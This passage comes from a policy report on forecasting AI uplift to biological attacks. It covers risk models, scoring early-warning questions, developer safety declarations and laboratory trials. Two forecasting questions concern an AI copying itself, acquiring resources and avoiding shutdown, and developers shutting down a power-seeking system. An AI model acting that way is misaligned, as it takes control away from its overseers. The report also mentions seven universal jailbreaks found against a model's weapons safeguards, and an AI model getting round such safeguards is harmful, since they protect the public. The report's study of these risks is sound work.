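Asking somebody how much a trial result changes the risk of an attack packs many judgements into one number. In his 2025 report for GovAI, Righetti separates them. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic, and calculates

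yearly risk = number of people × share able to make the virus × share whom nobody stops × chance that such a person tries that year × chance that the attempt becomes an epidemic

Multiplying by the deaths in such an epidemic, which he estimates at about 2.5 million with a very wide range, gives the expected yearly death toll. He estimates the first four factors separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others.

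His main scenario assumes that AI can coach people in the laboratory and help them plan an attack. The share of graduates able to make a complex virus rises from 1% to 11%, an increase that a randomised trial could in principle detect. He also assumes that graduates and the others become twice as likely to try.

His central estimate is that, without AI, about 89,000 people could make the virus and avoid being stopped. Together they would make an attempt about once every 130 years. One attempt in five would start an epidemic, so the risk of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year. With AI, he estimates that 981,000 people would be capable, an attempt would come about once every 19 years, and the risk would be about 1.0% a year.

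In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, even though Righetti assumes that most of them become more willing to try. The risk rises less because the newly capable are mainly graduates and others without a doctorate. In his baseline, someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology has a 0.3 in a million chance of trying in any year, ten times a graduate's. A trial that counts how many more people can do the work will overstate the rise in risk if those people are less inclined to do it than those who already could.

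The novice trial bears on one of these factors, the share able to make the virus. An ordinary calculation from its counts gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups that runs from 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. That is evidence against a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models, on tasks easier than those in Righetti's scenario. The trial did not measure how many graduates want to start an epidemic, which Righetti estimates from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a survey and interviews. If ten times as many are willing as he supposes, the risk is ten times higher both with AI and without it.

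Righetti acknowledges that this makes his results uncertain. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the range without AI is above his central estimate with it. The sevenfold increase may be more reliable than either level, because some errors, such as one in the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, change both levels by the same factor and cancel out. But officials need the levels to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents.

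The estimates can be set beside those from the two surveys:

| Assumed result | Who judged it | What the risk covers | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top virology team on a written test | Specialists in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task | The same specialists | The same | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
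| 25% of novices with AI and 5% without it complete the core tasks | Respondents to Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 50% of novices with AI complete the core tasks | The same respondents | The same | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| 10 more graduates in every 100 can make a complex virus, and AI can help plan an attack | Righetti for GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |

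Righetti estimates the largest multiple, even though his laboratory gain is half the 20-point gap that Parry and colleagues' respondents considered. His scenario involves a harder task and adds help with planning, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. He also leaves out accidents and governments. The surveys include both, which adds to the risk before and after and so shrinks the multiple.

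GovAI has published two sets of results from this model. The full report gives probabilities of 0.15% and 1.0%, with about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. The undated summary on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6%, with about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. Neither is marked as the newer version. The summary's probabilities match the median answers of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report, but those medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, not 10,000. The full report is better to cite because it shows how Righetti arrived at his figures.

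The gap between 0.6% and 1.0% is tiny compared with the ranges around both numbers, but it is large enough to change a decision. A safeguard that removed the whole increase due to AI would save the official 8.5 units a year on the full report's figures and 5 units on the website summary's. If it cost 8 units, she would buy it after reading the report but not after reading the summary.

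## Choosing early questions that say something about later attacks

Laboratory trials and forecasters' time cost money, so somebody has to choose which trials to fund and which early results to forecast. Researchers have proposed ways to score candidate questions before anyone knows the answers.

### What makes an event a leading indicator

A *leading indicator* of an attack is an event that people can observe before the attack, that changes a sensible person's estimate of the risk, and that leaves enough time to act. Many events meet only two of these conditions.

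If investigators establish that an attacker relied on a chatbot at every stage, many people may change their estimates of the risk, but the finding will come too late, after the attack. Anyone can check long before an attack, with ample time to respond, whether next year's best model beats this year's on written biology tests. But nearly everyone already expects it to, so confirming this would change hardly any estimates.

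How early a warning must come depends on who will act on it. Police who intercept a message the day before an attack may still be able to stop the attack. The same message comes too late for a government that needs six months to bring in a rule making gene-synthesis companies screen their customers.

### Rigour, relevance and a mixture of questions

Good early questions are hard to find because the questions that resolve quickly and clearly tend to be only loosely connected to the harm. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about a model's exam score is rigorous because it resolves soon and nobody disputes the result, while a question about a mass-casualty attack is relevant but may take decades to resolve. They recommend a portfolio of both types, so that the strengths of each offset the weaknesses of the other.

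For the rigorous part of the portfolio, they suggest *question clusters*, groups of short-run questions that all bear on one distant outcome. Their example is a scenario in which AI causes upheaval in white-collar employment by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early signs, chosen to correlate strongly with the outcome but only weakly with one another.

The safeguard example shows why weak correlation between the signs matters. An official who thinks the higher risk only 20% likely needs a ratio of hits to false alarms above 8, so the indicator with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, a ratio of 4, has no value to her. Suppose she gets another indicator with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. Both raise an alarm 64% of the time when the risk is high and 4% of the time when it is low, a ratio of 16. If she buys the safeguard only when both alarms sound,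 she gains

0.2 × 0.64 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.04 × 8 ≈ 0.26 units a year.

Two indicators that are useless to her separately are therefore useful together, unless one merely copies the other, in which case the ratio stays at 4. Two written tests of the same model are probably close to copies. A written test and a laboratory trial are less alike, as the novice trial showed.

Karger and colleagues concede that a cluster depends on the hunches of the people who pick it, and that nobody can objectively check whether they picked well from the vast number of possible signs. They therefore require question writers to explain how each early event connects to the later one.

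### Conditional trees and the Evidence Ratio

A *conditional tree* starts from a distant outcome and adds earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Each event splits the tree into a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and forecasters give probabilities for what follows on each branch. In one tree that Karger and colleagues invented, the distant outcome is a catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. The tree splits first on whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and then on whether the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2045. Such growth is 45% likely after a "yes" on the programming test and 10% likely after a "no". At the ends of the branches, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 20%.

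They contrast this with a tree that splits first on whether the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series in 2030. Fast growth is 15% likely whether the team wins or loses, so learning the result wouldn't change a forecast of fast growth.

To measure the difference, they propose asking a panel of skilled forecasters for conditional forecasts and calculating an *Evidence Ratio* for each early event. If *X* is the later outcome and *A* the early event, it is

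| mean of *p*(*X* if *A*) − mean of *p*(*X* if not *A*) | ÷ ( ε + average of the two standard deviations )

Here *p*(*X* if *A*) is one forecaster's probability of the later outcome *X* if the early event *A* happens, and the means are averages across the panel. The standard deviations measure how widely the panel's forecasts spread on the "yes" branch and on the "no" branch. The small constant ε keeps the ratio finite when everyone agrees. An early event scores well if it moves the average forecast a long way and the forecasters broadly agree about where it moves to.

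The ratio ignores how likely the early event is. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of human extinction but is extremely unlikely, while a naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would barely raise them. They advise question writers to aim between such extremes, but their formula doesn't reflect this advice.

### Information value

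*Information value* takes the probability of the early event into account. It is the amount by which learning the answer to the early question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the later one:

information value = *H*(*p*) − *q* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)

- *q* is the probability that the early event happens.
- *p*₁ is the probability of an attack if it happens, and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't.
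- *p* is the probability of an attack before anyone knows, which must equal *q* *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) *p*₀.
- *H*(*x*) is the *entropy* of an event with probability *x*, a measure of uncertainty equal to −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen, or certain not to, has none.

Take a repeat of the novice trial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it shows a fivefold gain from AI, and borrow two of the survey medians for the yearly risk of attack, 0.7% after that result and 0.2% otherwise. The risk before the trial is then 0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.25%. Its entropy is 0.0252 bits, because an attack is unlikely to begin with. After a fivefold result the entropy would be 0.0602 bits, and after any other result 0.0208. The information value is

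0.0252 − 0.1 × 0.0602 − 0.9 × 0.0208 ≈ 0.0005 bits,

or about 1.8% of the 0.0252 bits that somebody would gain by learning for certain whether an attack would happen.

A fivefold result would leave people less certain, because it would move their estimate from 0.25% to 0.7%, further from zero. The information value is still positive because it averages over both possible answers, and the more likely answer is mildly reassuring.

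The 1.8% is on the same scale as the scores that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) published in *Conditional Trees* for questions about AI and human extinction. They take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability has moved from an old one, and average it over the "yes" and "no" answers, which gives the formula above. They then divide by the entropy of the later question. One rater put extinction at 0.1% and the early event at 0.5%, and would have raised extinction to 10% if the event happened. For these figures, the formula gives 25% of the maximum, which matches the score in *Conditional Trees*.

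In the table, the Evidence Ratio and information value disagree about three invented early events. The first has the trial's figures, with invented spreads.

| Early event | Chance that it happens | Mean attack risk if it does, and if not | Standard deviations, in percentage points | Evidence Ratio | Information value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial shows a fivefold gain | 10% | 0.7%, 0.2% | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8% |
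| Very rare event with the same effect | 0.01% | 0.7%, 0.2% | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.003% |
| Event with a small effect that everyone agrees on | 10% | 0.25%, 0.20% | 0.01, 0.01 | 5 | 0.04% |

The Evidence Ratio is the same for the trial and the very rare event, although the trial is about 700 times as informative, and it is much higher for the small effect than for either. Its denominator also makes it less suitable for attack risks, because wide disagreement about the level of risk lowers the ratio, even if every forecaster would multiply their own estimate by five after the same result. In one group, the middle half of the estimates differed by a factor of 200. Information value avoids this problem because researchers can calculate it for one person at a time.

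But this method depends entirely on what people say they would believe. Few researchers have tested whether people forecast accurately under an assumption, and many people struggle to do it consistently. If an attack has a 0.25% chance and a trial result has a 10% chance, the risk of an attack after that result cannot exceed 2.5%, because otherwise the chance of both happening would be greater than the total chance of an attack. McCaslin and colleagues had to build a check for this error into their survey.

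### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and catastrophic risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely it was that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Then they asked which event, at least 10% likely by some nearer date, would change that probability most. Most interviewees repeated the exercise for two later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 for the best questions and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, loosening some thresholds to make a "yes" more likely.

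Eight superforecasters, all doubtful that AI would cause extinction, scored the questions. They first spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes each on a shortlist. For comparison, most of them also scored popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers had chosen mainly by how many people were forecasting on them.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The platforms had not been trying to collect informative questions, so the result mostly shows that asking for them directly helps.

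The table gives average scores for some of the questions, as a share of the maximum. A second group of 11 experts, who thought extinction much more likely, scored some of the same questions.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and specialists judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
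| AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI system that has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will become cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
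| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (the highest-scoring popular question) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

The ranking within this list is weakly supported. The 3.55% score for AI systems shutting people out comes largely from the rater whose figures gave 25%, and without that rater the average is about 0.5%. The million-death question is also at the top because of a single rater. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions.

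The raters were not consistent either. For the questions resolving by 2030, their one-minute scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with their 20-minute scores two months later. Some of the change may come from the extra thought or from the researchers rewording a few questions in between. The advantage of the interview questions as a group is more reliable. Without the question about AI shutting people out, the other six interview questions for 2030 still average about 0.8%, against 0.1% for the popular ones.

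The pathogen question is the most closely related to attacks. It scored well with the superforecasters because most of them found it at least somewhat informative, with no extreme ratings. They gave it a 39% chance of resolving "yes". McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions have an advantage because they concern only whether harm is feasible, not whether anyone would want to cause it. An event that also requires a willing attacker is much less likely, which lowers the question's score. Laboratory trials benefit in the same way. However, the experts gave the pathogen question one of their lowest scores, and on average would have lowered their estimate of extinction after a "yes".

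The experts also found the later questions much more informative than the early ones, with averages of 5.9% for 2050 to 2070 and 0.63% for 2030 (p = 0.043). The superforecasters saw little difference. If the experts are right, an official who insists on years of warning must accept weaker evidence, at least about extinction.

Seven of the superforecasters then built a conditional tree from four of the leading questions, giving a probability for each of the 16 combinations of answers. Their average estimate for extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.2% if the pathogen question and the million-death question both resolved "yes", which they thought 2.8% likely, and fall to about a third of 0.94% if all four questions resolved "no". In the earlier survey the average had been 0.25%, and it rose mostly because two of the raters roughly quadrupled their estimates. New evidence or further thought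 had therefore changed the group's average by about as much as many of the events in the tree would.

### Questions that would settle a disagreement

A question can inform one group and be useless to another, so people who must agree on a policy may need to measure a question's value by how much it would reduce their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for early questions that would do this. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group a median of 31.

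At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Several participants attributed their changes to events outside the project.

One of the best early questions was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said they would worry more after a "yes", because they trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The worried group would worry somewhat less after a "no", because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

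That 5% measures how much two people's disagreement would shrink, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the "value of discrimination", so it can't be compared with the 1.8% for the trial or the scores in the 2024 study. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated information value, and at least half the participants in each group had at least one question that scored 5% to 10% of the maximum or more. A sceptic who starts at 1% might give such a question a 20% chance of "yes", and her estimate would rise to 3.4% after a "yes" and fall to 0.4% after a "no".

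For both groups, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But the question would make a poor warning, because colleagues who are all waiting for one another to become alarmed will learn nothing until one of them looks at the evidence.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from sources that none of their questions for 2030 would resolve. The groups differed on how fast the world changes and how much weight to give long chains of reasoning. People who disagree about biological attacks may differ in similar ways. If one person thinks hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic and another thinks many people do, both could accept a trial's result in full and still disagree almost as much as before.

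### Language models as question writers

Interviews are expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues found experts more willing to suggest questions than to score them, so they thought LLMs might do some of the work. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs write informative questions, using price movements on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events.

The researchers took 293 Polymarket questions that had already resolved, leaving out sport, cryptocurrency and weather. For each one, they chose a 30-day period at random, gave a model up to ten news articles from before it began, and had the model write a smaller question that would resolve within the period and bear on the larger one. Another model then determined when and how the smaller question resolved. The researchers compared the larger question's average market price in the 24 hours before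 that moment and the 24 hours after, and converted the change into bits. Smaller questions that could not be resolved scored zero.

| Source of the question or timing | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Weakest model tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.009 |
| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 |

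Randomly chosen moments score above zero because prices are always moving. Only the top three models in the table significantly beat random timing. Dai and colleagues tested eight models without correcting for the number of tests, so the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4, which were significant only at the 5% level, are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 7% of the way from random timing to hindsight. Nobody could reach the hindsight score in practice, since some of the largest price movements came from surprises or noise.

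The scores rose with general ability across the eight models (correlation 0.90), so newer models may do better. Dai and colleagues could not include the latest models, because those models' training data might already contain the outcomes of the events.

One of their examples shows how much the wording matters. The larger question was whether anyone would return any of the stolen Louvre jewels by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's version also required charges. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October and the market moved sharply, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders had already absorbed the news, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

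People who write questions about AI uplift could lose information in the same way. If a question resolves only when an official body endorses a trial's result, it may resolve months after everyone has read that result. Requiring the endorsement makes the question more rigorous, but the answer may come too late to change anyone's mind.

This test would be hard to repeat with questions about attacks. Dai and colleagues needed heavily traded markets and hundreds of resolved questions, and neither exists for attacks. The possible scores are also smaller. If the yearly risk is 0.25%, even a perfect early question could supply only 0.025 bits, about a fifth of the hindsight score, so such questions have to be judged by the share of that maximum they supply.

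### When an informative answer is no help

Information value does not account for what anyone could do with the answer. The official whose safeguard costs 8 units buys it if the yearly risk is above 1.1%, and the one whose safeguard costs 2 units buys it if the risk is above 0.5%. The table compares the trial result with an invented result that is rarer and more alarming. Before either result, the risk is 0.25%, so neither official buys.

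| | Trial shows a fivefold gain | Rarer, more alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 10% | 1% |
| Yearly attack risk if it happens | 0.7% | 2% |
| Yearly attack risk if it doesn't | 0.2% | 0.23% |
| Information value, as a share of the maximum | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Decision value if the safeguard costs 8 units | 0 | 0.09 units a year |
| Decision value if the safeguard costs 2 units | 0.2 units a year | 0.15 units a year |

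The trial has more information value for both officials. But a fivefold gain would not change what the official with the expensive safeguard does, since 0.7% is below her threshold, so she should prefer to ask about the more alarming result. The official with the cheap safeguard would buy it after either result, and the trial is worth more to him because a fivefold gain is ten times as likely as the more alarming result. An answer loses decision value if it arrives late, but its information value stays the same.

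A more serious problem is that the top-rated question in the 2024 study resolves "yes" only after AI has killed more than a million people. The superforecasters thought this was about 6% likely by 2050, and a "yes" would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of 23 on average. That makes it strong evidence about extinction, but it would come too late for an official who wants to prevent the million deaths.

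Its wording also requires specialists to judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. A "yes" would be so alarming partly because governments would have had a terrible warning and failed to use it. If they responded well, the question would resolve "no", so it is more useful for recording whether the world heeded a warning than for providing one.

An event can be a leading indicator only of a larger or later harm. The million deaths, for example, are a leading indicator of extinction. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Matsumoto came too late to serve as a warning for the people it injured, but the police could have treated it as a warning of the Tokyo attack nine months later.

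A "yes" on Metaculus's question about 100 infections would likewise come too late for those 100 people, but it might come early enough for a government to prevent an epidemic that would kill 100,000. How strongly a government should react depends on how often small biological attacks precede large ones, and there have been too few of either to estimate this.

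## Possible early-warning questions compared

A small attack can be a warning of a bigger one, but officials would rather have a warning before anyone falls ill. They could ask whether an AI developer will declare a model dangerous, an official body will conclude that AI helps attackers, a laboratory trial will show a large gain from using AI, or the police will stop a plot in which someone used AI.

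A good early-warning question leaves enough lead time, has an answer that would change the estimated risk of attack, can be resolved without dispute, and has a response planned in advance for a "yes". A government that waits for the answer before debating its response can use up all the lead time.

| Event | Lead time | Effect on the estimated risk | Clean resolution | Action tied to a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
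| A developer declares that a model has reached a threshold | Enough for safeguards, if the developer has prepared them | Small | Easy to date, hard to interpret | The developer's own safeguards |
| An official or expert body finds uplift | Shorter, because the finding follows the evidence | Depends on the evidence behind it | Poor unless the criteria fix the words | None |
| A repeat trial shows a large gain | Months, while newer models keep appearing | Moderate | Good | None so far |
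| Police foil a plot, or a small attack occurs | None for that attack, perhaps years for a larger one | Potentially large | Poor | Prosecution, and perhaps new laws |

### Declarations by AI developers

Large AI companies publish rules that set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a level called ASL-3, the first time it had gone beyond its baseline protections. It added filters that check requests and answers for a narrow class of weapons material, and offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. It also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model.

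Anthropic applied the stronger protections without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy calls for them whenever the company has not established that a model is well short of the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model did not need the protections, but the company had already begun work on them because it expected a later model to need them.

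OpenAI made a similar declaration that July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In its safety report, *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI chose to treat the product as High, which triggered safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse help with weapons, put automated monitors on all of its traffic, and set up a process for banning dangerous users and, in extreme cases, reporting them to the police. On a set of hard examples, the stricter monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless, so the safeguards also affect biologists with legitimate questions.

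Outside groups tested the model and its safeguards, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. SecureBio found the model about as capable as o3, but better at tasks that require searching many sources. Over four rounds of testing, Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks (single methods that defeat the safeguards on many requests), which OpenAI fixed.

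Such a declaration may justify only a small increase in anyone's estimate of the risk of attack. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice to that extent. It reasoned that because each new model had been slightly better than the last and recent ones were already close to the threshold, small gains would eventually cross it. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critical post on the AI Lab Watch blog, also concluded that it performed much like o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5* has the same precautionary wording for the next major release.

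A declaration may therefore reflect the developer's caution more than the model's danger. Suppose a company makes a declaration 90% of the time when its model would give novices major help, and 60% of the time when it would not, because the company cannot rule out that it would. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought major help 50% likely would raise that estimate only to 60%. The declaration would not change the decision of an official who needs a ratio above 2, even if major help always meant high risk.

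With the same numbers, the absence of a declaration is better evidence, because it is four times as probable if the model is harmless. It would lower the 50% to 20%. However, developers of leading models now make declarations. Anthropic uses two thresholds, and a model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic treated even its new small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as meeting CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026), so a question about whether its next leading model will meet that threshold would be almost worthless.

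The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach it, but still gave the model broader safeguards than its predecessor, including limits on access to biology research that could do good as well as harm. A yes-or-no question about CB-2 would not have shown this change. It would also have recorded a confident "no" and a doubtful one in the same way, hiding a warning from June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described the same finding for the related model Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

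Few outsiders have checked the CB-2 findings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which assesses the public evidence on another Anthropic model, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold. But it notes that this finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as AI acting on its own, but disclosed no such testing for chemical and biological weapons.

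### Wording a question about a declaration

In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters began predicting whether OpenAI would report a model with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by the end of 2025 (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, 2024). That wording came from OpenAI's 2023 rules, under which it scored models in several categories before any safeguards. OpenAI revised the rules in April 2025, and by July it was deciding whether to "treat" a launch as High in a "Biological and Chemical" category, which leaves out the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

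The question was one of several in a survey that Binksmith, Dean and Lifland ran with 421 respondents (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). It resolved "yes", against a median forecast of 30% (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). A companion question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI had dropped that category.

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have reached that level. That may be true, but the resolution alone does not show it. A forecaster could have judged the model's abilities correctly and still lost points by underestimating OpenAI's caution.

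A question could instead require a developer to state that it has determined that a model crosses the threshold, not just that it is treating the model as if it does. One reader, commenting on a post titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, could not tell the two apart for ASL-3. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* leaned towards resolving "yes" if a company announced rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge, and considered this roughly equivalent to ASL-3 or High. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted those levels without claiming that experiments had shown such knowledge conclusively. In October 2026 Anthropic still wrote that it "treats" its models as CB-1, so a question that required a firm determination might have stayed at "no" for more than a year after the safeguards came in.

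Companies can also change the threshold. In June 2025 Metaculus opened a question on when Anthropic would report "CBRN risk level 4". Anthropic has since replaced that label with CB-2 and then reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the later text requires a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but someone who had forecast a date under the old text could reasonably call it a higher bar. Question writers can keep the threshold fixed by copying the definition into the criteria on the opening day, though the company may then stop reporting against it.

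### When a warning comes years early

Early-warning questions can also fail because the event happens long before specialists expect it, as when LLMs matched top virologists on a written test. An official who had trusted the specialists' forecast and planned to have a law ready by 2030 would have had five fewer years to prepare than planned.

OpenAI's declaration was less of a surprise. In June 2025 its executives said publicly that they expected their next models to reach High soon (Fortune, 2025). On 1 July Metaculus opened a question about when this would happen, and its only forecaster estimated April 2026. OpenAI made the declaration in July 2025. One person's estimate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it shows that a question with few forecasters can be of little use, even when the developer has announced what it expects.

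Officials can reduce this problem by using the forecast to decide whether to prepare and waiting for the resolution only to make the final decision. Suppose the higher risk in the safeguard example begins when a model crosses some threshold. The safeguard takes a year to set up, and starting now instead of waiting costs an extra 1 unit. If a model crosses the threshold this year, starting now avoids a year without the safeguard, which is worth a net 4 units. At a probability of 30%, the expected gain is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 units, which is more than the extra cost, so the official should start now. The survey's median forecast for OpenAI's declaration would have been high enough to justify preparing, even though it looks wrong given the outcome.

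### Findings by official and expert bodies

Legislators give more weight to a finding by a government institute than to a company's statement about its own product. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is the most developed attempt to forecast such a finding. The question can resolve "yes" by the end of 2029 through a statement by a listed body or an official study, but also through an academic study, an officially documented attack or foiled attempt, or a new regulation that cites the risk from non-experts.

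Counting regulation toward a "yes" is a mistake if the question is meant as a warning. A government worried by the 70% forecast could pass a precautionary rule, which would resolve the question "yes" without any new evidence. Citing that "yes" in support of the rule would be circular.

The other routes vary widely in the strength of their evidence. A randomised trial run for a government would be far more informative than a sentence in an annual report, yet either would resolve the question as "yes". One of the listed bodies, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry group whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies already treat their own models as able to help novices, so a statement from the Forum might only repeat what they have said.

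The criteria also list the US AI Safety Institute, which had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by the time it tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards. Anthropic notes that the center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A question that runs for years needs a rule about successor bodies, and this one has none. Its author is open to changing the criteria, which would help with the names but make earlier forecasts harder to interpret.

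An official body could make its findings more useful by estimating risk directly. GovAI recommends that developers turn test results into risk assessments, with a qualitative account based on national security expertise and a quantitative one that shows where experts disagree. If Britain's institute published a yearly probability of attack with and without AI, forecasters could predict that figure. An official could also compare it with the 1.1% threshold at which she would buy the safeguard, which she cannot do with the phrase "materially lowered barriers".

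No government has committed to act on these findings the way a developer commits to act on its own threshold. The findings also take time, because the body has to wait for evidence, agree on a text and publish it.

### Repeats of laboratory trials

Repeating the novice trial would give a clearer answer, because the researchers can choose their measure before they start. If a new trial had as many participants as the last one and AI raised the share who complete the core tasks from 5% to 25%, the trial would show a statistically significant difference more than nine times in ten. If AI made no difference, a significant result in its favour would appear about one time in forty. Such a result would therefore be nearly 40 times as likely with that gain as with none, which makes it much stronger evidence than any declaration has provided.

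That is evidence about work in a supplied laboratory. Even a fivefold gain would little more than double the outbreak risk estimated by Parry and colleagues' respondents. Most of the information is lost in the link between the laboratory and an attack.

A question about such a trial has to specify whether the models' safeguards are on. Active Site ran its trial with them off to measure what the models could do. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran a much cheaper experiment on the protected product, in which contractors with scientific training outside biology took two written quizzes with and without it. Average scores were 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect. This result is evidence about whether the safeguards work, but hardly any evidence about what someone could do with an unprotected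 copy. A question that asked only whether "a controlled trial" would find uplift could resolve on either kind of trial.

The criteria should also specify the date by which the trial must begin and the models it must use. Otherwise a result published in 2028 might concern models from 2026. The question should resolve when the researchers post their results, without waiting for journal publication.

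This kind of evidence is lacking for chemical weapons. The novice trial covered only biology, and OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category because it considers the biological danger more severe. An official would learn very little from a good biology trial about whether AI helps someone carry out a chemical attack.

### Foiled plots and small attacks

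Laboratory trials can't show how many people want to carry out an attack. Plots provide some evidence, and Righetti's model shows how much they could add. His central estimates imply one unstopped attempt about every 130 years without AI and every 19 years with it. The table compares the evidence from five years of announced plots with that from five years of epidemics, and assumes that police foil and announce one plot for each attempt they miss.

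| What happens in five years | Probability without AI's help | Probability with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one announced plot | 3.8% | 23% | 6.1 |
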